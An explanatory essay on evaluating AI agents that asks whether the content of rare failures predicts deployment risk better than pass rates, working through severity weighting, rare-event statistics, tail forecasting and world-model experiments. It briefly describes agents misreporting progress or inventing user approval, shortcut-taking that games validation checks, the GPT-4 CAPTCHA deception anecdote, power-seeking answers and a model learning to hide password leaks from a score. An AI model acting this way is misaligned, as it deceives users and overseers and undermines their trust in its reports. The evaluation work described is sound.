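# Whether the content of an AI model's rare failures predicts real-world risk better than its success rate

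## What the question asks

AI developers and outside evaluators compare models mainly by how often they succeed on tests. A benchmark gives a model tens or hundreds of tasks, software marks each attempt as passed or failed, and the share of passes becomes the score. Companies rely on these scores when deciding which models to release or buy. The score does not show what the model did when it failed, and researchers disagree about how much that matters for predicting real-world harm.

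The disagreement matters most for AI agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define an agent as a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input. In practice, it is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands, edit files or query databases, so its mistakes can be actions as well as wrong answers.

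Suppose two coding agents each complete 900 of 1,000 test tasks, so both score 90%. All 100 of agent A's failures are syntax errors, which stop the code from running, so the programmer notices at once and tries again. Agent B fails the same way 99 times, but in its other failure it deletes a branch, a separate line of work in the version-control system Git, along with anything on it that nobody had copied elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a syntax error with a deleted branch to argue that pass/fail scores obscure a critical difference in risk.

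A deployer, the organisation that uses an agent, has to decide how much the deletion should count against agent B. If it recurs at the rate seen in the test, an organisation that runs 10,000 tasks a month will lose about ten branches a month, so ignoring it seems reckless. But one event in 1,000 runs is weak evidence about a rate, and a badly written task may have caused it. Agent A may also only have been lucky, so rejecting agent B over a single run seems hasty.

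### Success rates

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task has defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including instructions, reasoning, actions and results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. An automated grader is software that scores the trial, either fixed code such as unit tests or a second language model applying a written rubric.

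Graders can pass bad runs and fail good ones, so a grader's list of failures is only a rough list of what went wrong. In *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) use a grader that compares the final database with the one correct version and checks the agent's replies for the required information. They acknowledge that an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation, against company policy, and still pass. Anthropic describes the opposite case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

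The success rate, or pass rate, is the share of test tasks that a model completes correctly, but usage varies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used "pass rate" for the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts, while its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* uses the term for the share of attempts that succeed. Two standard measures avoid this ambiguity. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k succeed.

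*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives formulas for a single task with independent attempts. If R is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − R)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is R^k. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.1^5, or 0.99999, and a pass^5 of 0.9^5, or about 0.59.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that with many tasks, the calculation has to be done for each task and then averaged. Suppose an agent always solves nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth. The success rate is again 90%, but pass^5 is now 0.90, because every failure falls on the same task. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.69 on one attempt, 0.87 on pass@8 and 0.44 on pass^8. If every task had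 carried the same 0.69 chance of success, pass@8 would have been about 0.9999 and pass^8 about 0.05. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, tied at 0.29 on one attempt, but their pass^8 scores were 0.16 and 0.00, because GLM-5.2 solves some tasks reliably and Kimi K3 solves almost none reliably.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the standard pass@k formulas also assume that earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. Testers can restore the environment between trials, but a company's code repository stays as the agent left it. A retry after a syntax error takes a few minutes, whereas a retry after one of agent B's deletions starts from a damaged repository, so the 0.99999 no longer applies.

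### Failure content and severity

Failure content covers what the agent did, its apparent reasons, and the effect. For agent B, it includes the deletion, the reasoning before it and the report after it. The transcript might show the agent treating the branch as an empty duplicate, which would suggest a mistaken internal picture of the repository. It might show the agent later claiming that the user had approved the deletion, when no user had. Or it might show a mistyped name. Each points to a different cause, and so to different situations in which the agent is likely to fail next.

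Evaluators can count failures by type as well as describe them. *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incompletely specified tasks, sorts all runs into successes, timeouts, other unfinished runs and noncompliant completions, where the agent finished the job but broke a requirement. DS-Flash's success rate was 5.3 percentage points higher than that of the related model DS-Pro. Its timeout rate was 17.2 points lower, but its rate of noncompliant completions was 8.2 points higher. A deployer who can tolerate slow work but not broken requirements would have reason to prefer DS-Pro despite its lower success rate.

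Severity is how much harm a failure does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it separately from frequency. A language model judge looks for violations of set constraints, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and weights each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average weight of those violations. By this measure, an agent with low-severity violations in 8% of tasks carries the same risk, 0.02, as an agent with high-severity violations in 2%.

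That result depends heavily on the weights. On a scale that stops at 1, a lost production database can never count as worse than four trivial lapses, and most deployers would weight it far more heavily than that. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. Averaging would hide an agent's rare catastrophes among its many harmless runs.

### Three things to predict

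Deployment is the use of a model by real users or on real systems, after testing. "Predicting risk in deployment" can mean predicting how often a known failure will happen, how much harm it will do, or whether a kind of failure that nobody tested for will appear.

The simplest forecast of risk is based on how often a model fails. As a first approximation, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the volume of use by the probability of failure per use. Even this requires a decision about content, because someone has to define failure. In that study, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%, so the forecast for each model depends on which of these counts as failure. The forecast also depends on how often the relevant situation arises. *How Should AI Safety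 Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a 1% failure rate on a rare type of request means far less exposure than the same rate on a common one. Forecasts are weakest for rare failures, which appear so seldom in testing that evaluators can estimate their true rate only roughly.

The harm a failure causes depends on its severity and on the circumstances, such as whether backups exist and whether a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Success rates don't measure severity or circumstances, so a deployer needs at least a crude severity label on each failure to distinguish agents A and B, which have identical rates.

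*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of an unseen kind of failure as the probability, after t test runs, that the next run will produce a failure substantively different from all those observed so far. This probability, which statisticians call the missing mass, can only fall or stay level as testing continues. The classic example is the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a species not yet on the list. Li and colleagues let the developer decide what makes a failure different. One option they suggest is to call a failure new if the fixes already made for earlier failures would not have prevented it. Content and counting are hard to separate here, because someone has to compare failures to decide which are new, and the estimate then comes from how often new ones appear.

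The basic version of this method assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as the tasks in deployment. But much of the worry about unseen failures concerns out-of-distribution conditions, which are unlike those a model was trained or tested on. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) ran 16 models through tasks containing a single hazard, such as a faulty tool or a planted instruction, and through tasks combining several. Of the failures flagged in the combined runs, 18.9% occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs, so testing hazards one at a time would have missed them. These failures all belonged to categories that the researchers had named beforehand, so the finding concerns known kinds of failure in unexpected conditions.

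### The competing claims

The strong claim is that the content of a model's rare failures predicts risk in deployment better than its success rate does. The weak claim is that this content adds information the success rate lacks, so a forecast using both will beat one using the rate alone.

Most published advocates of studying failures defend something close to the weak claim. The UK AI Security Institute warns that models with similar pass rates may differ in safety, because one may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading transcripts is necessary, but they do not call it sufficient. Rabanser and colleagues go somewhat further, adopting the safety engineering principle that a system which fails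 in expected ways is preferable to one which fails rarely but unpredictably. This principle concerns which system to prefer and leaves open which measurement predicts risk better.

The weak claim is in one sense hard to deny, since a success rate alone doesn't measure how severe the failures are. The version worth testing is that a model's observed failures predict similar failures in deployment. Agent B's deletion may be the first sign of a tendency to take destructive shortcuts that will recur in deployment, or it may be an accident of one run.

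Opponents reply that agents should be judged by outcomes. They argue that an agent that reaches the right result by an unforeseen route has shown it is capable, and that evaluators worried about damaging actions can test for those separately. Kirgis and colleagues answer that benchmarks are meant to predict later behaviour, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if conditions changed slightly. This explains why the route could matter, but it does not establish that people who study the route make better forecasts.

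A related objection is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a model with 100% accuracy, but reply that current models remain far from that on realistic agent tasks. Another problem with the objection is that as scores on a test approach 100%, they distinguish less between models, and the few remaining failures become the main thing to compare.

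The more damaging criticism is that anecdotes mislead. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and observers took this as evidence that she could combine signs to make new meanings. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in the much-repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA, because a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

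Summerfield and colleagues accept the use of examples, but ask that each come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a description of the circumstances. To meet that standard, a report would have to replace "an agent deleted a branch" with something like "one deletion in 1,000 runs, when the agent was told to tidy a repository". Their criticism applies mostly to failure content reported without a denominator, and defenders of the weak claim don't need to rely on that.

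### What a fair test needs

Benchmark designers rarely check their scores against the deployment outcomes they are supposed to represent, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026). To compare the two predictors fairly, evaluators would need to record the success rate and classify the failures under written rules before release. They would turn each into a forecast, then compare both forecasts with what happened after release, using the same measurements for every model. The order matters because anyone who rereads old transcripts after an accident is likely to find something that looks like a warning.

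The closest template for testing this question is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before they inspected the data from real use, then applied the same graders to real conversations. They checked whether their list missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones. These checks cover unlisted kinds of misbehaviour and frequency, but not harm. The blinding was imperfect because the forecasts incorporated a change to the method made after the model's release. The study's baselines were the previous model's misbehaviour rates and results on deliberately difficult prompts, not an ordinary success rate.

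The gravest failures can be too rare for testing to catch reliably. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The tested system also has to match the released one. *Incident-Arena* (2026) found different failure patterns across combinations of model and surrounding software, and its design could not strictly separate the model's effect from the software's. A record of failures made with one set of tools may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model fails with another.

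Developers also complicate the comparison by fixing the failures they find. If agent B's developer reads the transcript and blocks branch deletion before release, the agent deletes no branches after release, and the deletion seen in testing wrongly looks like a false alarm. Evaluators would have to record such fixes alongside their forecasts, or score the forecasts only on failures the developer didn't fix.

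## What statistics can infer from a few failures

Engineers who compare hazards want to know how much harm to expect, as well as how often something goes wrong. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table in which each row holds a scenario, its probability and its damage. Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding up the rows gives the expected loss, the basic measure in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook. For an AI agent, the rows are kinds of failure:

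expected loss per task = sum, over all kinds of failure, of rate × severity

Comparing agents by success rate amounts to giving every failure the same severity.

Suppose agents C and D each fail 20 of 1,000 test tasks, so both have a success rate of 98%. Each of C's failures costs 1 unit, roughly the price of having a programmer redo the task. D has 19 failures that cost the same and one that costs 10,000 units, such as wiping a customer database. Over the whole test, C loses 20 units and D loses 10,019, with 99.8% of D's loss coming from a single run.

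Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance. D loses about 10 units per task on average, and so would an agent that wasted 10 units on every task. A company could budget for the steady waste, but losing the database might ruin it. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to keep the whole curve, which shows the probability of reaching each level of damage. In the test results, C and D both lost at least 1 unit on 2% of tasks, but only D lost 10,000 units, which happened on 0.1% of tasks. Kaplan and Garrick also want the analyst to state the uncertainty about each frequency, which is very large for D's 10,000-unit failure.

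### One costly failure, or none

The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 5,600 per million for one failure in 1,000 runs. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, 1,000 runs would contain at least one such failure only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, they would contain one or none only 2.5% of the time. If each failure of this kind causes a loss of 10,000 units, D's expected loss from them could be anywhere from 0.25 to 56 units per task. Twenty failures in 1,000 runs give a range of about 12,000 to 31,000 per million. The top of that range is about 2.5 times the bottom, compared with about 220 times for the single failure.

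The usual error bar, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, is unsuitable here. For D's costly failure it runs from about −960 to 2,960 per million, and no rate can be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) documents similar problems in simulated evaluations with few questions, and recommends Wilson score or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson interval for D's failure is about 180 to 5,600 per million. Its upper end is close to that of the Clopper-Pearson interval, but its lower end is about seven times higher. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper-Pearson lower bound stays at zero until the first failure appears, and then jumps.

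C had no costly failures, but its true rate may still be above zero. If a failure has probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming zero deaths or complications. For C, the bound is 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 per million, which is well inside the range for D. If the two agents had the same true rate and produced one costly failure between them, D would be the one that failed half the time. So although the test losses differ by a factor of 500, they are weak evidence that D is the riskier agent.

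By the same rule, bringing the bound down to one in a million requires three million clean runs. A failure with a true rate of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs.

A count of zero also means little if the testers would have missed the event. The *τ-bench* grader, for example, would report no skipped confirmations even if there were many. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it covered and for how long.

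Kaplan and Garrick add a single row to the table for all the failures that nobody has imagined, and treat the fact that none has happened yet as evidence about their rate. This works better for a type of power plant with decades of operating records than for a model released last month. After 1,000 runs without an unforeseen failure, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three.

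### What the content of a failure adds

So far the calculations have used only how much harm D's worst failure did and that it happened once. The failure's content may also be evidence about what kind of agent D is. Suppose the transcript shows that D wiped the database because some records in it were making a validation check fail. One hypothesis is that D takes shortcuts, doing whatever makes a check pass. The other is that D makes ordinary mistakes and this was one of them.

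By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under the alternative. If evaluators start with a 10% probability that D takes shortcuts, the odds are 1 to 9. If an agent that takes shortcuts is 20 times more likely to produce the observed failure than one that doesn't, the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If a 98% success rate is equally likely under both hypotheses, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

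The example assumes that the evaluators can learn nothing from the success rate. In practice they might learn something from it. An unexpectedly high rate can be a reason to suspect shortcuts, because shortcuts that satisfy a grader raise the score.

The factor of 20 also depends on how the evaluators found the failure. Suppose ordinary agents and shortcut-taking agents both fail 2% of tasks, but one in ten of a shortcut-taking agent's failures is destructive, compared with one in 200 of an ordinary agent's. An evaluator who picks one of D's 20 failures at random and finds that it is destructive can use the full factor of 20. But evaluators usually read all 20 failures and remember the worst. D's other 19 failures were harmless, and a failure is slightly more likely to be harmless if it comes from an ordinary agent (a probability of 0.995, against 0.9 for a shortcut-taking one). Together,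 those 19 failures reduce the factor from 20 to about 3, and the probability that D takes shortcuts from 69% to about 25%.

Under these assumptions, a shortcut-taking agent would have 2,000 destructive failures per million tasks and an ordinary one 100. The evaluators should expect 290 per million from D before the test. Afterwards they should expect about 570 if they count the 19 harmless failures, or about 1,400 if they wrongly ignore them. The raw count of one in 1,000, or 1,000 per million, falls between those last two forecasts. Reading the failures roughly doubles the forecast, but only because the evaluators already had some idea of how often each kind of agent fails in this way.

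*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes how one author's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test was new and none of the previous 13,000 babies had tested positive, so its false-alarm rate was unknown. If the test never gives a false alarm, Casey certainly has the disorder. If it gives one false alarm per 13,000 babies, the probability that she has it is 4.9%. At the rule-of-three limit of three per 13,000, the probability is 1.7%.

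Smith and colleagues started from a rough prior estimate of one false alarm per 1,000 tests, which the 13,000 negative results lowered to one in 14,000. That put the probability that Casey had the disorder at 5.3%. Two other priors they tried imply about 1% and 11%. With one false alarm in 14,000, and assuming the test catches every real case, a positive result is 14,000 times more likely for an affected baby than for a healthy one. The disorder was still improbable because so few babies have it. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

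A cautious-looking bound doesn't solve the problem either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. In Casey's case, the highest plausible false-alarm rate gives the lowest probability of illness, which is not a cautious estimate for a sick child.

For AI agents, the equivalent of the false-alarm rate is how often agents that don't take shortcuts produce failures that look like shortcuts. Evaluators could estimate this rate by studying models whose habits they already know. In at least one such experiment, a natural inference about the cause of a failure turned out to be wrong. Until someone estimates the rate, a factor of 20 mostly reflects how strongly a transcript impressed its reader. In the example, a factor of 5 would give a probability of 36%, and a factor of 2 would give 18%.

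Smith and colleagues' method can also improve the estimate of how often D's costly failure will recur. It treats prior knowledge as an imaginary record of earlier trials and adds the new results to it. If experience with similar agents counts as 10,000 runs with one such failure, adding D's test gives two failures in 11,000 runs, or about 180 per million. Adding C's gives one in 11,000, or about 90 per million. If the experience counts as only 1,000 runs with a tenth of a failure, the estimates become 550 per million for D and 50 per million for C. D's one failure makes it look twice as risky as C in the first case and eleven times as risky in the second, where evaluators knew less about similar agents beforehand.

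### Multiplying up to deployment

Evaluators can multiply a failure rate by the expected volume of use to estimate the number of failures, as Keita Broadwater does in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The paper's testing method comes from reliability engineering, where testers stress components with heat or high voltage to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts from 18 risk categories of the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024 and ran each prompt 100 times on each of four models at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, labelled every response.

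The table gives the resulting forecasts for Gemma and GPT-OSS under three definitions of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Harmful content, no clear refusal or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma looks worse on every row, but weighting failures by severity can reverse the order. A deployer who doesn't mind a missing refusal, and who considers gibberish at least 70% as bad as harmful content, would expect more harm from GPT-OSS. The labels also depend on the judge's instructions, under which any reply to a harmful request that lacks an explicit refusal is a failure, even if it contains nothing dangerous.

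These figures apply only to queries like the test prompts. If one query in 1,000 in deployment resembles them, Gemma's 19,504 failures per 100,000 become about 20 per 100,000. Broadwater treats every response as an independent event and acknowledges that this is a simplification. This assumption doesn't affect the expected number of failures, but it does affect the uncertainty around that number. The 9,000 responses from each model cover only 90 prompts, so they are much weaker evidence about new prompts than responses to 9,000 different prompts would be.

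Broadwater also concludes that ordinary shallow testing hides the difference between the models, because Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 with three responses per prompt. A safe response scores 1, a missing refusal 0.5 and anything worse 0. Applying the same scoring to the labels from the 100-response runs gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Taking more samples at the same temperature should make an average more precise, not lower it by six to ten points, so something other than the number of responses probably explains much of the drop.

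### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Multiplication is no help when a test contains no failures, since zero times any volume is zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how close each query comes to producing a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth try, and the probability of compliance varies from one wording of the request to another. The method has four steps:

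1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converting back to a probability gives a forecast for the worst query in deployment.

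The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at high scores.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10^−4). On the fitted line, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, as it does here from 6 to 4. One query in 10,000 should then exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although no test query came near that rate.

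Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using four Anthropic models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The tail method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, and 72% were within a factor of ten. A baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

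The method did better at predicting how common the worst queries would be. Jones and colleagues set a threshold that hardly any test query had crossed and forecast the share of all queries above it. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about six, compared with at least 2,000 for the baseline. They also predicted how often system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst prompt was only about 15%, but such answers may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

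In most of the misuse tests, the "behaviour" was a single fixed sentence. Calculating a model's probability of producing one sentence takes a single pass through the model, whereas estimating the chance of any harmful response takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use fewer. The method alters the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, samples from the altered model, and weights each response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Its estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

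Testing one response per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In Angell and colleagues' brute-force results, Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but with 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. Testing only one wording of a request can also miss harmful behavior. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was about one in a million, and a harmless-looking paraphrase raised it to 19%.

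Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same mix, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to what works. Testing on replayed conversations, as OpenAI has done, brings the mix closer to real use but can't include requests that nobody has made yet. The method also can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for, because researchers have to name an unwanted behaviour before they can measure its probability.

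*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Having only a few high scores adds noise to any such forecast, and this usually pushes the forecast up. Underestimates arise when the tail curves upwards instead of following a straight line, or when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

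Fitting a better curve can't make up for missing inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a forecaster who sees only common inputs can't predict how a model will score on rare ones unless the two are related. They propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far rarer. They caution that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. For example, a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. They checked full replies for this and found no leaks, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

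Reading failures is another way to find the missing inputs. An evaluator who has read the failure in which D wiped a database can write 300 variations on that task, each with records that make a validation check fail, and run D on all of them. If D wipes the database in 30, its rate on such tasks is about 7% to 14%, a proportionally far narrower range than 25 to 5,600 per million. The evaluator would still need to learn how often such tasks occur in deployment, which usage records may show.

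## Experiments where the true world is known

An evaluator who reads a failure can usually only guess at its cause. Some researchers avoid this problem by training models on small artificial worlds, such as a street map or a board game, whose rules they know completely. They can then check whether a model's errors predict how well it will handle changed conditions better than its success rate does. Most of these experiments test whether a model has learned a coherent world model, an internal representation of how things in its world are arranged and how they change.

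### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments.

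The models differed mainly in the routes they learned from:

- The shortest-path model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- The traffic model learned from 31 million routes that were shortest once the researchers had added imaginary traffic.
- The random-walk model learned from 91 million routes that wandered through the streets at random.

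All three models did very well on ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, meaning a street led that way. For origins and destinations they had not seen paired in training, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues use a column-filling game to explain why legal moves are weak evidence that a program tracks the board. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full on (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3%, of possible boards. Any move is legal on those boards, so a program that picks a column at random, ignoring every earlier move, scores above 99%.

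Two boards can allow the same single moves but different sequences of moves. Suppose the first column holds 998 discs on one board and 10 on another. Any single move is legal on both boards, but dropping three discs in a row into the first column is legal only on the second. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two distinct states, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

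Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea. One of them, compression precision, uses pairs of different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a correct map should accept the same ones after each. They sample 30 continuations after one route, and the model fails if it gives any turn in them a probability below 1% after the other route. Compression precision is roughly the share of pairs that pass.

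The distinction test uses pairs of routes that lead to different states. A sequence of moves separates two states if it is legal from the first but not from the second. Distinction recall is the share of these separating sequences that the model also treats as separating. Distinction precision is the share of sequences the model treats as separating that really are. A model needs to do well on both compression and distinction. The model that drops discs at random treats all boards alike, so it gets a perfect score for compression and zero for distinction recall.

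The table lists compression precision alongside the share of routes that were valid when the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Model | Compression precision | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
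| Traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random-walk | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path and random-walk models had the same success rate without detours, so that rate could not have predicted the gap between 8% and 100%. An average route in the shortest-path data has about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of routes should contain one. About a third of the shortest-path model's routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a route fail.

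Compression separated the fragile models from the robust one, but the score depends heavily on how probable a turn must be to count as acceptable. The random-walk model scored 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and 0.99 with one in a million, although it scored better than the other two models at every threshold tried.

A larger problem is that Vafa and colleagues ranked only three taxi models, and an irrelevant measure would put three models in the right order by chance one time in six. The random-walk model had also seen about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-path model, and far more varied ones, so someone who knew only the training data might have guessed the result.

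*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds four more models, all trained on the random walks. One learned in the standard way, by predicting the next turn. Two (MTP and JTP) also learned to predict several turns ahead, and one (NextLat) learned to predict its own next internal state.

| Model | Legal next turns | Valid routes, no detours | Compression precision | Valid routes, 75% detours |
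|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| JTP | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| MTP | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Compression predicts robustness only loosely here. The standard model scored twice as high on compression as JTP but was slightly less robust. The share of valid routes is a better predictor, ranking the four models in the same order as the detour results. The models' shares differ by less than two percentage points, so the match may be luck, but it still counts against the idea that compression always predicts better than a success rate. Success on whole routes is more demanding than success on single turns, because one illegal turn among dozens makes the route invalid.

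### The same error rate with different errors

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They asked each model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then used a program to trace the routes along real streets. The program added a false street only when a turn matched no real one, and chose the false street that let the rest of the route continue as far as possible. The map for the random-walk model was full of impossible streets. Some were labelled "northwest" but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers above neighbouring streets.

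A model with a perfect map that occasionally wrote down the wrong direction would also produce some false streets. To see how many, the researchers took correct routes and changed a direction at random in some of them, matching the share of routes the model had got wrong (20% for the random-walk model). The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the map drawn from the model's routes.

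The two sets of routes in this control had the same success rate and differed only in the content of their errors. The success rate therefore could not distinguish them, but plotting the errors would show that the model was not making random slips.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Vafa and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not measure how far each was from the truth. The random pairs of intersections were also unlike those in training, which is why the share of valid routes fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%. But maps drawn from more typical pairs were also incoherent.

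The error rates were also matched only loosely. A later study of the same model found that 19% of routes between such pairs failed to reach the destination, but only 8.5% contained an illegal turn. The 20% that Vafa and colleagues matched therefore probably included many routes that had no illegal turns but never reached the destination. If so, the randomly damaged routes contained more illegal turns than the model's and still gave the cleaner map, which strengthens the finding.

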